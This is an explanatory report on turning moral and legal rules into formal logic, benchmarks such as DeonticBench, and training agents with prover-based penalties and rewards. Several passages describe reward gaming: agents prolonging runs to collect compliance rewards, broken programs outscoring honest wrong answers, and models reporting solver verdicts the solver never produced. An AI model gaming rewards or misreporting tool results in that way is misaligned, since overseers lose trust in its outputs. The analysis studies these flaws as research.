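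All three formulas are consistent, and a prover would accept any of them. Most doctors would reject O(¬r → k) once they saw what it leaves out. Choosing between the other two is harder, because it depends on whether the speaker meant "unless" to permit telling or only to limit the duty. Someone who thinks the doctor must warn the person in danger needs a fourth formula, r → O¬k.

The letters also leave some choices unstated, such as whether r covers a small risk, or a risk to the patient alone. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) argues that "faithful" has no precise meaning until someone fixes the vocabulary, what each symbol stands for, and the background assumptions. Even a simple word can be ambiguous. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives the example of "positive", which some people take to include zero and others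 don't. It also reports that models sometimes leave part of a sentence untranslated.

### Translate, prove, repair

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, published in January 2026, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino test language models on moral arguments. Each case has some premises, a hypothesis, and an explanation of why the hypothesis follows. The system works in a loop:

1. A language model translates all three into formulas of a chosen logic and sketches a proof.
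2. Isabelle checks that the formulas are well-formed and that the premises and explanation do not contradict each other.
3. Isabelle's automatic tools try to derive the hypothesis.
4. If they fail, the system sends the failed step back to the model, which rewrites the explanation and tries again, up to three times.

The dataset, called BENR (Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning), contains 103 cases. Of these, 47 concern bioethics, including 13 on euthanasia. The other 56 cover classical logic, common sense, default assumptions, and the relations between words such as "must" and "may".

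Farjami and colleagues ran the cases with GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model in four logics. Three were the deontic logics from LogiKEy: KD (another name for SDL), Åqvist's system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic. The fourth was first-order logic, which has no operator for obligation, so even the step from "you must" to "you may" needs an extra premise.

| Logic | Proofs found, DeepSeek | Proofs found, GPT-4o | Syntax errors, DeepSeek | Syntax errors, GPT-4o |
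|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 42.7% | 39.8% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| KD | 76.7% | 77.7% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| System E | 60.2% | 51.5% | 16.5% | 12.6% |
| Carmo and Jones | 61.2% | 74.8% | 19.4% | 5.8% |

The best result was 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%), for GPT-4o with KD. The models, especially DeepSeek, wrote more malformed formulas in the two richer deontic logics. But with GPT-4o, KD led Carmo and Jones's logic by only three cases, and that lead came from the simpler material. On the bioethics cases, GPT-4o found 39 proofs in Carmo and Jones's logic, 36 in KD and 6 in first-order logic. First-order logic did best on the common-sense cases, with 8 proofs in 10 cases, compared with 5 in KD.

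Part of the gap between KD and first-order logic may come from the level of detail in the translations rather than from obligation. The KD prompt calls for a single letter for each action, while the first-order version breaks sentences down into events and participants. A more detailed translation captures more of the sentence's meaning, but it also has more pieces that must match before a proof goes through.

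### What a successful proof means

In one BENR case, a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises also include the principles that you should respect other people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that you ought to give the treatment. The explanation given is that the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but does not count here because the patient is not competent to decide.

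The proof failed at first in every logic because nothing connected these reasons to an obligation. In KD, GPT-4o added the premise that you ought to treat when the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treating no longer counts. In Carmo and Jones's logic, it added that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. This premise became a conditional obligation to treat, given that the patient is not competent, and only the attempt in this logic ended in a proof.

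That premise is close to the conclusion. Many people would accept it, but Isabelle could not check whether it is true. A model asked to prove the opposite hypothesis could have added the premise that a refusal is binding even when the patient is confused, and Isabelle could have verified that proof too. The success rate therefore measures how often a model can find consistent premises from which a given answer follows, not how often the answer is morally right. Farjami and colleagues state in a footnote that they make no moral claim about how anyone should decide the cases. A useful control would be to ask the model to prove both the hypothesis and its opposite, and count how often only one proof succeeds.

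The consistency check in step 2 rules out empty proofs, in which a model "proves" a hypothesis by writing an explanation that contradicts the premises. It would have rejected Singh's proof that joking is permissible. But the check cannot rule out a premise that restates the conclusion, because such a premise is consistent.

The check is also weaker in Carmo and Jones's logic, where conflicting duties can imply that anything possible is obligatory, without producing a contradiction. A duty to treat the patient could then follow from an unresolved conflict between autonomy and wellbeing, and the proof would still pass.

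### "Must", "may" and "can choose to"

A model that misunderstands "must" and "may" is unlikely to translate them correctly. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested this understanding without a prover. They asked five models whether a conclusion follows from one or two premises about what people must or may do. For comparison, they asked questions with the same logical form about what is certain or possible. The benchmark has 640 single-premise problems about norms and 480 about knowledge, plus 480 syllogisms of each kind.

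GPT-4o scored best overall on norms. In the table, "with examples" means the prompt included one solved problem for each pattern of reasoning.

| Task | Norms | Knowledge | Norms, with examples | Knowledge, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single premise | 84.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Syllogisms | 78.3% | 62.9% | 92.3% | 84.0% |

Psychologists have often found that people reason more easily about norms than about other subjects. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o also did better on syllogisms about norms than on other syllogisms, but it did worse on single-premise problems about norms than on other single-premise problems. The gains from adding examples are hard to interpret, because a model can copy the form of a solved problem without understanding it.

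The content of a problem also affected the models' answers, although it makes no difference to validity. On the single-premise problems about norms, GPT-4o scored 94% when the statements agreed with common sense, 87% when they used made-up words, and 72% when they contradicted common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". The paper's detailed scores show that all five models did best on common-sense content, although the paper lists Phi-4 as doing worst on it.

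GPT-4o without examples accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" only 57% of the time, yet it always accepted the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The wording explains some of this apparent inconsistency. In one problem, the premise is that you must take care of your health, and the conclusion is that you can choose to. GPT-4o rejected the inference because "can choose to" suggests that you are free not to. Most people would probably reject it too, so here the benchmark's translation of "permitted" is at fault. "Can choose to" is one of five phrasings for permission in the benchmark, so it probably does not account for all the errors.

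The answer key also departs from SDL. Ozeki and colleagues count the intuitive answer as correct for Ross's paradox and the two free-choice patterns. These patterns make up 160 of the 640 problems, so a program that applied SDL perfectly would score 75%, lower than GPT-4o. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether a model agrees with the researchers about what ordinary English means.

The models had more trouble with syllogisms containing "not". For example, if first-year students must submit an assignment and Mia is not a first-year student, we cannot conclude that she is exempt, because another rule may require her to submit it. A model that draws this conclusion might also translate "if" as "only if", which would exempt everyone the rule does not mention.

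Real policies cause similar difficulties. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a language model sorted 443 institutional rules into obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and got 86.9% right. It misread 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. The paper attributes these errors to the ambiguity of "may", which can also mean "might". That cannot fully explain them, because "might" does not express an obligation. A simple statistical classifier that counted words and gave extra weight to terms such as "must" got 90.3% of the same rules right.

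### Newer models

Current models have far surpassed GPT-4o and the other models in the BENR and Ozeki studies, so those scores are out of date as a measure of ability. Tests of newer models, mostly in mathematics and law, suggest that faithfulness is still a problem.

In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise a bad translation. They gave eight models 460 mathematical statements with translations into Lean, along with the definitions and conventions needed to interpret them. The models had to match phrases in the text with pieces of the code and mark each match as faithful or unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra, released in autumn 2026, was best at finding defects, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects.

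The researchers then removed the surrounding text from some items, so that nobody could tell whether the translation was right. The best model recognised this in only 28.2% of these cases and gave a definite verdict in the rest. This is worrying for moral text, where the intended meaning is often unclear. Moral terms such as "harm" and "autonomy" also lack agreed definitions, unlike most mathematical terms.

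The test is strict because a model gets credit only for locating the faulty phrase. It also measures how well models judge translations rather than how well they produce them. But people find the task hard too. One theorem in the benchmark is meant to hold for both real and complex numbers, but an earlier expert-made dataset included a translation that covered only the complex case, which other experts later corrected.

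### Premises that nobody wrote

Contracts are closer to moral rules than mathematics is, because they leave much unsaid. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether statements follow from clauses in real confidentiality agreements. One clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer might conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but strictly this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

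When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by this strict standard, 71 conclusions that the original dataset had accepted no longer followed. A faithful translation will therefore often support fewer conclusions than a lawyer expects. The models tended to fill such gaps with assumptions. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request added permissions and duties that continue after the contract ends.

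Wang and colleagues compared answers computed by a solver with answers from a model that wrote the formulas and reported what the solver would find. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model in both conditions, scored 74.5% with the solver and 83.0% when it reported the result itself. The higher score is less trustworthy than it looks, because all the models sometimes reported that a conclusion followed, or was contradicted, when the solver had found neither. The rate of this error ranged from 15.3% for an open OpenAI model to 52.5% for Qwen2.5. Anyone who relies on such a system should check that the verdict comes from the solver's output.

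### Ways to check a translation

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check translations. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the formula back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, the two formulas were equivalent for between 45% and 67% of the rules. Repairs raised this to 95% in the best case, where GPT-5.2 translated the wildlife rules and Claude decided which step needed fixing.

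The two formulas can be equivalent and still misstate the original rule. If the first formula for the doctor's rule leaves out "unless a life is at risk", the English version will leave it out too, and the second formula will match the first. A separate language model, itself not very reliable, compared the original rules with the English versions and found a serious change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed the solver's test and about 29% of those that failed. Exceptions were among the hardest rules to repair, because the English version tended to restate them as ordinary rules and the second formula then reversed their meaning.

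Comparing translations by different models avoids some of this, since the models may not make the same mistake. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* compared translations of ten provisions of EU law by nine models from early 2026. Of the 304 pairs of translations with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one possible case. In one case, a company sells police a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four translations of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibit this and four do not. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause, so the comparison found a real ambiguity in the law.

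Another disagreement came from a simple mistake by one model, which required both of two conditions for a contract term to count as "not individually negotiated" when either is enough. The comparison could not reveal a second error about the same provision, because that model and another both made it.

Test cases can catch errors that the translations share, if someone knows the right answers. The two columns of results for the doctor's rule are enough to tell its three formulas apart. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) automates a similar test for mathematics. A model writes statements that should follow from the original sentence and others that should not, and Lean checks them against the formula. This caught 89.6% of mistranslations in their benchmark, with false alarms on 3.0% of the good translations. Having a model judge the translation directly caught 63.3%, and checking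 only that the formula was well-formed in Lean caught 41.2%. Right answers are hard to get for moral rules, because a model that misinterprets the rule may make the same mistake in the test cases, and people may disagree about them.

The remaining check is human review. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, had one model turn data-protection rules into code while four others scored the results. People then examined 120 of the 400 samples that had passed, chosen because they seemed clear, and still found serious errors. In one sample, the code ran correctly and contained no contradiction, but it applied an exception too broadly. The sample concerned an employer that hires a health provider to examine its workers. The law lets the provider process their medical data, but the code extended this exception to the whole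 programme, so the employer's personnel department could also see workers' anxiety scores and medication.

Reviewers are fallible too. Two people who labelled the confidentiality clauses for Wang and colleagues agreed on only 81% of them, and disagreed mainly about whether a conclusion needed an unstated assumption. Wang and colleagues suggest having a solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict, so that a lawyer only has to decide whether to accept them. In the case of the confused patient, a doctor or ethicist would have to decide whether a refusal made without competence can be overridden, before a model adds that premise to complete a proof.

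## Has an automatic check of norms been used to train AI systems, and what did they learn?

Researchers have used automatic checks of norms to train AI systems in two settings. In simulated worlds, agents received a penalty whenever a prover for deontic logic showed that they had broken a rule, and they learned to break the rules much less often. In the other, a language model received a reward when a program it had written correctly answered a question about tax, baggage fees, immigration or housing. The model improved at some of these tasks, mostly by imitating correct programs before the rewards began. In both settings, the check compared the system's output with a rulebook or an answer key supplied in advance.

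### From a proof to a penalty

A reinforcement learning agent plays many games and learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action in a given state, such as a position in the game. To make the agent respect a norm, programmers usually attach penalties to the forbidden actions by hand. This is easy for a speed limit but harder for rules that refer to each other. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a ban on proceeding at a red light, with an exception for turning right when it is safe. To apply this ban, a program also needs to know that turning right counts as proceeding, and which movements count as unsafe.

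In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced the "normative supervisor", a module that leaves this work to a prover. It goes through four steps each time the agent has to act:

1. It lists the facts of the current state, such as where the other characters are.
2. It adds the norms, written in defeasible deontic logic, which uses priorities to handle exceptions. It also adds the rule that the agent can take only one action at a time.
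3. The prover, SPINdle, derives what is obligatory and what is forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions from the agent's options. If no action is left, it allows the ones that conflict with the fewest rules.

This filter works on an agent that has finished training, so the agent learns nothing from it. Neufeld turned the same verdicts into a training signal. The agent receives −1 if SPINdle proves that its action is forbidden, and 0 otherwise. It keeps separate estimates of future points and future penalties, and can combine them in two ways. Under strict priority, the agent considers only the actions with the lowest expected penalties and picks the one with the highest expected points. Under weighting, it multiplies the penalty estimate by a fixed number and adds the result to the points estimate.

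Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which strategies are most compliant. Doubling every penalty, for example, doubles every total and leaves their order unchanged. The size therefore doesn't matter under strict priority, but under weighting someone still has to make an arbitrary choice about how many points a violation is worth.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Neufeld tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets while avoiding ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", Pac-Man can eat the ghosts too, for 200 points each. The rulebook requires Pac-Man to be benevolent. It also says that eating a person is not benevolent and that a blue (edible) ghost counts as a person. From these rules, SPINdle can derive that Pac-Man must not move into the cell of a ghost he could eat.

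The agents trained on 9,000 games in a small maze with one ghost, then played 1,000 test games.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Penalty during training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Filter during play | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalty and filter | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Strict priority and weighting gave identical results. The penalty cut violations to a sixth, but the agent still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. The filter prevented this completely but made the agent play badly, because the agent had learned its strategy without the norm. Neufeld compares it to a car that plans a route along a private road and has to turn back at the entrance. An agent trained with the penalty learns a different strategy from the start, so the filter rarely has to intervene. The agent with both the penalty and the filter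 ate only one ghost, by accident, when Pac-Man collided with it while eating the power pellet.

Neufeld then added a rule explicitly permitting the agent to eat the blue ghost. Agents trained with the penalty went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game, the same as the agent with no norms. The reward therefore measured only whether SPINdle could prove an action forbidden under the current rules. Whoever wrote the definitions had already decided whether a ghost should count as a person.

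A larger maze with two ghosts has too many states for the agent to store an estimate for each, so it estimated rewards from a few features, such as how many ghosts were nearby. With weighting, the penalty reduced the total number of ghosts eaten per game from 1.67 to 0.03. Strict priority failed because Pac-Man stayed at his starting point, where he could not violate any norm.

Permissions also caused a problem in the larger maze. When Neufeld permitted eating blue ghosts but not orange ones, the agent kept avoiding both. SPINdle's verdicts were correct, but the features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour, so the agent could not learn the difference. After Neufeld replaced this count with a separate one for each colour, Pac-Man ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game. Even with a correct reward, an agent cannot learn a norm if its features omit the distinction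 the norm depends on.

The method does not depend on a particular prover. Hatschka and colleagues rebuilt the supervisor with DLV, a solver that looks for sets of conclusions satisfying all the rules, and ran it on the same game.

### Duties after a breach

The simple penalty cannot handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, shows this with a merchant who gathers wood and ore and carries them across a map to a market. Bandits attack in certain areas, and the merchant can fight, hand over the goods or try to escape. The merchant has two duties:

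- Stay out of dangerous areas.
- If bandits attack in a dangerous area, negotiate. Handing over the goods counts as negotiating.

The merchant must pass through one dangerous area on the map but can go around another. After training with the simple penalty, the merchant avoided the second area but fought the bandits in the first. Being there was already a violation, so every action received the same −1 penalty and the merchant chose the most profitable one. SDL fails on Chisholm's sentences for a similar reason.

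Neufeld's solution is to count violations. The agent now chooses in three stages:

1. Keep the actions with the lowest expected penalties in the long run.
2. Of those, keep the actions that violate the fewest norms now.
3. Of those, choose the most profitable.

Fighting violates both duties, while handing over the goods violates only the duty to stay away. The merchant trained in this way handed over the goods.

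On another map, the merchant could choose to enter one dangerous area or take a path that would later force it through two others. It entered the first area, breaking the rule once to avoid breaking it twice. However, the long-run estimate counts the steps at which the agent violates any norm, rather than the number of violations, and gives later steps less weight. So if the timing is similar, an agent would prefer one step that violates three norms to two steps that violate one norm each.

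Conflicts between norms raise a different problem. Suppose drivers must not speed, but a stronger rule requires speeding to take a dying child to hospital. Defeasible deontic logic lets the stronger rule override the weaker one, so a driver who speeds for this reason receives no penalty. Neufeld considers this right when the driver did not cause the conflict. But an agent whose own earlier choices created the conflict would also receive no penalty, so it would not learn to avoid such situations.

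The 2024 version also corrects the supervisor's original definition of a violation, which covered only actions that SPINdle could prove forbidden. Suppose the merchant has a duty to negotiate with the bandits, and can do so by either handing over the goods or singing. To detect a failure to negotiate, the old version had to turn this general duty into duties to perform each particular action. But the merchant can do only one thing at a time, so each duty would forbid the other action. In the new version, a violation occurs when SPINdle can prove that something is obligatory but cannot prove that it is the case, so either action satisfies the duty.

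Running a prover at every step of training is slow. Neufeld therefore had the program work out in advance how many violations each action would cause under every combination of the facts that the norms mention. This took about half a second, and the agent could then look up the answers. Training for 3,000 episodes took 21 milliseconds instead of 4.5 seconds. The speedup depends on the norms mentioning few facts, because each extra fact doubles the number of combinations, and 20 facts give more than a million.

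### Penalties without a prover

Defeasible deontic logic has no operators for time, so the supervisor cannot represent a duty with a deadline. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan addressed this in 2024 with "normative restraining bolts", a method that uses no deontic logic prover. They describe each way of violating a norm in temporal logic, for example "the deadline passes before the agent has paid". A program converts the description into a simple machine that follows the agent's progress and issues a penalty when the violation occurs.

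The method uses penalties to avoid a problem with an earlier version of restraining bolts, which was not designed for norms and rewarded agents for satisfying a description. The description "complies with the norm" is also satisfied when the norm does not apply. According to Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, an agent may then prolong its run to collect more rewards for compliance. For example, an agent rewarded for every minute without a lie would do best to say nothing and make the run last as long as possible.

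An extension treats each norm as a separate objective. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) presents a proof that, if the norms do not conflict, an agent that learns optimal behaviour minimises violations over time. A trained agent can fall short of optimal behaviour, as the Pac-Man agent did when it occasionally ate ghosts.

When norms conflict, the 2025 extension ranks them strictly. Neufeld and colleagues warn that in a risky environment, a strict ranking can make the agent ignore everything except the top norm, even when other behaviour would increase the risk only slightly. Pac-Man refused to leave his starting point for the same reason. Their version for deep neural networks lets a large improvement on a lesser norm outweigh a slight worsening on a more important one. It searches for penalty sizes that produce the behaviour the user wants,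 so the user has to decide which trade-offs are acceptable. The agent learns those trade-offs along with the rules.

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) use a deontic logic of their own to check whether an agent's strategy meets its obligations. If it does not, they modify the strategy directly instead of adjusting the agent's rewards. They argue that this makes the trade-offs easier to see.

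### Learning rules from a judge

The merchant broke a rule once to avoid breaking it twice. Many people who believe in strict duties would object, because they think it is wrong to tell a lie even to avoid telling two later. Dargasz (2025) argues in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* that using rewards to teach ethics fits most naturally with consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. Dargasz's alternative, developed in a master's thesis at Saarland University, keeps moral reasoning separate from the reward for the agent's ordinary task.

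The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the water if the agent bumps into them, and anyone in the water will drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent starts without the relevant moral rules and learns them from a "moral judge":

1. Someone falls into the water, and the agent ignores them and continues its delivery.
2. The judge tells the agent that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue.
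3. The agent adds a default rule, meaning a rule that allows exceptions: if someone is in the water, rescue them.
4. When the situation occurs again, the agent derives the duty and interrupts its delivery.

The judge can also teach priorities between rules, using John Horty's framework. Separate components then carry out the duties. A filter can block moves that might push someone off the bridge. A rescue takes a sequence of actions, so it requires a learned skill. Dargasz reports that in first tests the prototype learned duties from feedback and acted on them, although the tests also showed limitations in the design.

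In Neufeld's experiments, people write the rules and the agent learns to follow them. Dargasz's agent also learns the rules themselves and can cite the reason behind each duty, which makes its decisions easier to explain. But the feedback measures agreement with the judge, and the judge in these experiments is a program that follows rules. In one of Dargasz's examples, the agent learns that rescuing someone takes priority over not pushing people off the bridge, and pushes one person into the water to reach another. Dargasz calls this reasoning arguably sound. Many people would disagree, and a judge who did could teach the agent the opposite priority in the same way.

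### DeonticBench

Rules for language models are usually longer and written in ordinary text. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) contains 6,232 tasks, each with rules, the facts of a case and a question. About 85% concern state housing law. The others are about how much tax someone owes, whether a claim about someone's tax is correct, what an airline charges for baggage, and whether an immigration appeal succeeded. A model can answer directly or write a program to be run in Prolog, the language used to encode the British Nationality Act. The programs need no operator for obligation, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can find and apply rules.

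Dou and colleagues selected a small set of hard cases for testing. The table shows the best result in each area. For amounts, the score is the percentage of answers correct to within a dollar. For yes-or-no questions, it is macro-F1, on which random guessing gets about 50 when the two answers are equally common.

| Task | Hard cases | Best score | Model and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35 | 45.8% | GPT-5.2-Codex, program without examples |
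| Baggage fee | 80 | 95.5% | GPT-5.2-Codex, program with examples |
| Claim about tax | 30 | 70.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct answer |
| Immigration appeal | 28 | 71.5 | GPT-5.1, direct answer |
| Housing law | 78 | 46.8 | GPT-5.1, program with examples |

Models with tools have since beaten the table's best scores on immigration appeals and both tax tasks, so the table does not show the limit of what AI can do. The scores are also imprecise. OpenAI's o3 got 44.4% on tax owed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 60%.

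The way Dou and colleagues chose the hard cases also affects comparisons between models. They ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every task and looked for hard cases among those where at least one attempt failed. GPT-5.1 then beat GPT-5.2 in most areas, which they take as a sign that stronger general reasoning does not carry over to these tasks. But they chose the cases partly based on GPT-5.2's failures and not GPT-5.1's, which could explain at least part of the difference.

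Models did not reliably score higher by writing a program than by answering directly. On claims about tax, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0 when it answered directly and 43.9 when it wrote a program. Programs helped most clearly on baggage fees, but only when the prompt included solved examples, which raised o3's score from 18.5% to 90.8%. All the baggage cases use the same policy, so an example program may already contain much of the code needed for the next case.

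Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in cases where GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt:

- **Housing:** more than 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule.
- **Immigration:** the wrong rule was the most common error, followed by programming mistakes.
- **Tax owed:** the models most often recorded a fact incorrectly, such as whether someone was a dependant.
- **Baggage:** most errors were in the arithmetic, such as finding the cheapest way to count the bags.

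A proof checker would not catch most of these, because a program can run perfectly on the wrong statute.

### Training a model on the answers

Dou and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, leaving the hard cases out of the training data. The full training had three stages:

1. **Imitation.** The model learned to reproduce a reference program for each case. o3 had written these programs, and Dou and colleagues kept the ones that ran and gave the correct answer. People checked a sample.
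2. **Preference.** The model learned to prefer the reference program to one written by the untrained model.
3. **Reward.** The model wrote five programs for each case. A computer ran them and scored the results, and the model shifted towards the programs that scored above the group's average.

The table compares the untrained model with the model after all three stages, on the hard cases.

| Task | Program with examples, before | After | Direct answer, before | After |
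|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 1.3% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Baggage fee | 15.9% | 60.4% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Claim about tax | 29.1 | 54.0 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| Immigration appeal | 10.3 | 46.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| Housing law | 35.1 | 43.0 | 24.3 | 28.5 |

The largest gain was on baggage fees, but little of it came from the automatic reward. Imitation alone raised the score from 15.9% to 53.5%, and the preference stage raised it to 58.0%. The reward stage added 2.4 points, far less than the margin of error of about 10 points. For programs written with examples, the reward stage added the most on claims about tax, where the score rose from 43.1 to 54.0, but that test has only 30 cases and a margin of error of nearly 20 points.

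The baggage gain also disappeared when the prompt contained the full baggage policy but no solved examples. The model got 0% of those cases right both before and after training. Training had made it much better at adapting a solved example, but not at turning the policy into a program by itself. On tax owed, no combination of training and prompting reached 10% accuracy.

### What the program's reward measured

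In the third stage, each program received one of three kinds of score:

- **1** if it ran and printed the correct answer.
- **Up to 0.2** if it failed to run, depending on how closely the names of its predicates (the facts and relations it defines) matched those in the reference program.
- **0** if it ran and printed a wrong answer, or took too long.

Dou and colleagues added the partial score to guide the model towards the right structure. But a broken program can score higher than a working program with a wrong answer. On any case the model solves less than 20% of the time, it would score higher on average by writing a broken program with all the right names than by trying to solve the case. Giving working programs with wrong answers at least as much partial credit as broken ones would remove this incentive.

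The full reward is also imperfect because it depends only on the answer. The immigration dataset contains equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful appeals, so a program that always printed "Accepted" would earn the full reward on half of them without applying any law. Tax and baggage amounts are harder to guess, so a correct answer is better evidence that the program applied the right rules.

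The immigration answers record what the appeals office decided, which may differ from what the law requires. "Accepted" includes appeals that officials sent back for further work, for example because of missing evidence or a procedural error. A model trained on these labels learns to predict the office's decisions. If the office misapplied the law, a program that applied it correctly would get no reward. Similarly, the reward for baggage fees depends on the airline's policy and doesn't measure whether the fee is fair.

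### Tools instead of training

In the follow-up *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (June 2026) changed how the models read the rules without changing their training. They put the statute in a file the model could search, instead of putting all of it in the prompt, and gave the model tools for running calculations. The table shows results with Terminus-KIRA, a program that manages these tools and makes the model check its work before submitting an answer.

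| Model | Tax owed, direct | With tools | Baggage fee, direct | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30.3% | 60.0% | 2.5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.3% | 69.2% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.8% | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.0% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 8.4% | 22.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved on tax, from 36% to 54%. Dou and colleagues conclude that tools help frontier models and harm open ones, though their figures are more mixed. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, had the best tax result in the table, and Kimi K2, also open, improved on tax. But on baggage fees, every open model in the table did worse with tools.

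Part of the decline was due to speed, because each attempt was limited to ten minutes and counted as wrong if unfinished. With Terminus-KIRA, the open models ran out of time in about 25% of attempts and the proprietary models in 1.7%. The choice of tools also mattered. Qwen3.5-35B scored 37.1% on tax with Claude Code, slightly more than when it answered directly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ran with extended reasoning switched off, so their gains might have been smaller if they had been allowed to reason before answering directly.

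### Do higher scores mean new abilities?

A general doubt about verifiable rewards is that they may only make a model more likely to give right answers it could already find occasionally. DeonticBench's results do not settle this, because they measure how often a typical attempt succeeds, based on three or four attempts at each case. A better test would give the untrained model hundreds of attempts at each case and check whether the trained model solves any cases that the untrained one never does. For yes-or-no questions, someone would also have to read the programs, since repeated guessing will eventually produce the right answer.

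Some of the gains probably came from learning to write Prolog that runs. Before training, Qwen scored 10.3 on immigration appeals when it wrote programs with examples. A score this far below random guessing is possible because Dou and colleagues count a program that fails to run as a wrong answer. The score after training, 46.4, is still no better than guessing, so it is weak evidence that the model learned any immigration law.

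GPT-5.2's tax score doubled without training, which shows that a low score can underestimate what a model can already do. In a fair test of training, the untrained model would therefore get the same tools, examples and time as the trained one. The rules would also change between training and testing, for instance to a different airline's baggage policy, to show whether the model had learned to read a rulebook or only to reproduce the programs for one. Neufeld's experiment with a permission to eat blue ghosts did not test this, because the agents trained again after the rule changed.

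## Can a proof checker's verdict teach ethical judgment, or only bookkeeping?

The Pac-Man agent and the model trained on baggage fees each had a rulebook to follow. Moral questions have no agreed rulebook, but a reward could come from checking the reasoning itself. A model would state its premises and derive a moral conclusion, and it would earn a reward if a prover confirmed that the premises are consistent and the conclusion follows from them. Whether this could improve the model's ethical judgment depends on how much of ethics is reasoning well and how much is starting from the right premises.

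### Equal rewards for opposite verdicts

Suppose a murderer comes to your door and asks where his victim is hiding. Let l stand for "you lie to him", d for "you try to deceive someone" and v for "the victim survives". A model could submit this proof in SDL that lying is forbidden:

1. You ought not to try to deceive anyone: O¬d.
2. Anyone who lies tries to deceive: l → d, in every world.
3. So, by inheritance, you ought not to lie: O¬l.

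It could also submit this proof that lying is permitted:

1. The victim ought to survive: O v.
2. The victim survives only if you lie: v → l, in every world.
3. So, by inheritance, you ought to lie: O l. By axiom D, lying is then permitted.

Each pair of premises is true in a model with one acceptable world. For the proof against lying, it is a world where you neither lie nor try to deceive anyone, and for the proof in favour, it is one where you lie and the victim survives. Both proofs are valid and have consistent premises, so both receive the full reward.

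A prover would reject an answer that asserted all four premises, because saving the victim would then require a deception that the rules forbid. As with the shop's rules, the contradiction does not show which premise to give up.

The problem is general. Any verdict that does not contradict itself follows from a consistent set of premises, because the verdict can serve as its own premise. Banning premises that repeat the conclusion would not help much, since a model could write "if 2 + 2 = 4, lying is permitted" and add 2 + 2 = 4 as a second premise.

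Suppose a model trains as it did on the legal programs, shifting towards answers that score above the average of a group of five. If it writes three valid proofs that lying is forbidden and two that it is permitted, all five score 1, so the model learns nothing from the case. But if 90% of its attempts to prove "forbidden" succeed and only 60% of its attempts to prove "permitted" do, training will push it towards "forbidden" because those proofs are easier to write.

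The argument that a prover can teach only bookkeeping can be set out like this:

- A prover's verdict depends only on whether premises are consistent and conclusions follow from them.
- Opposed moral views can both pass this test.
- A reward cannot teach a model to prefer one answer to another if it pays the same for both.
- So a prover's verdict cannot teach a model which moral view is right.

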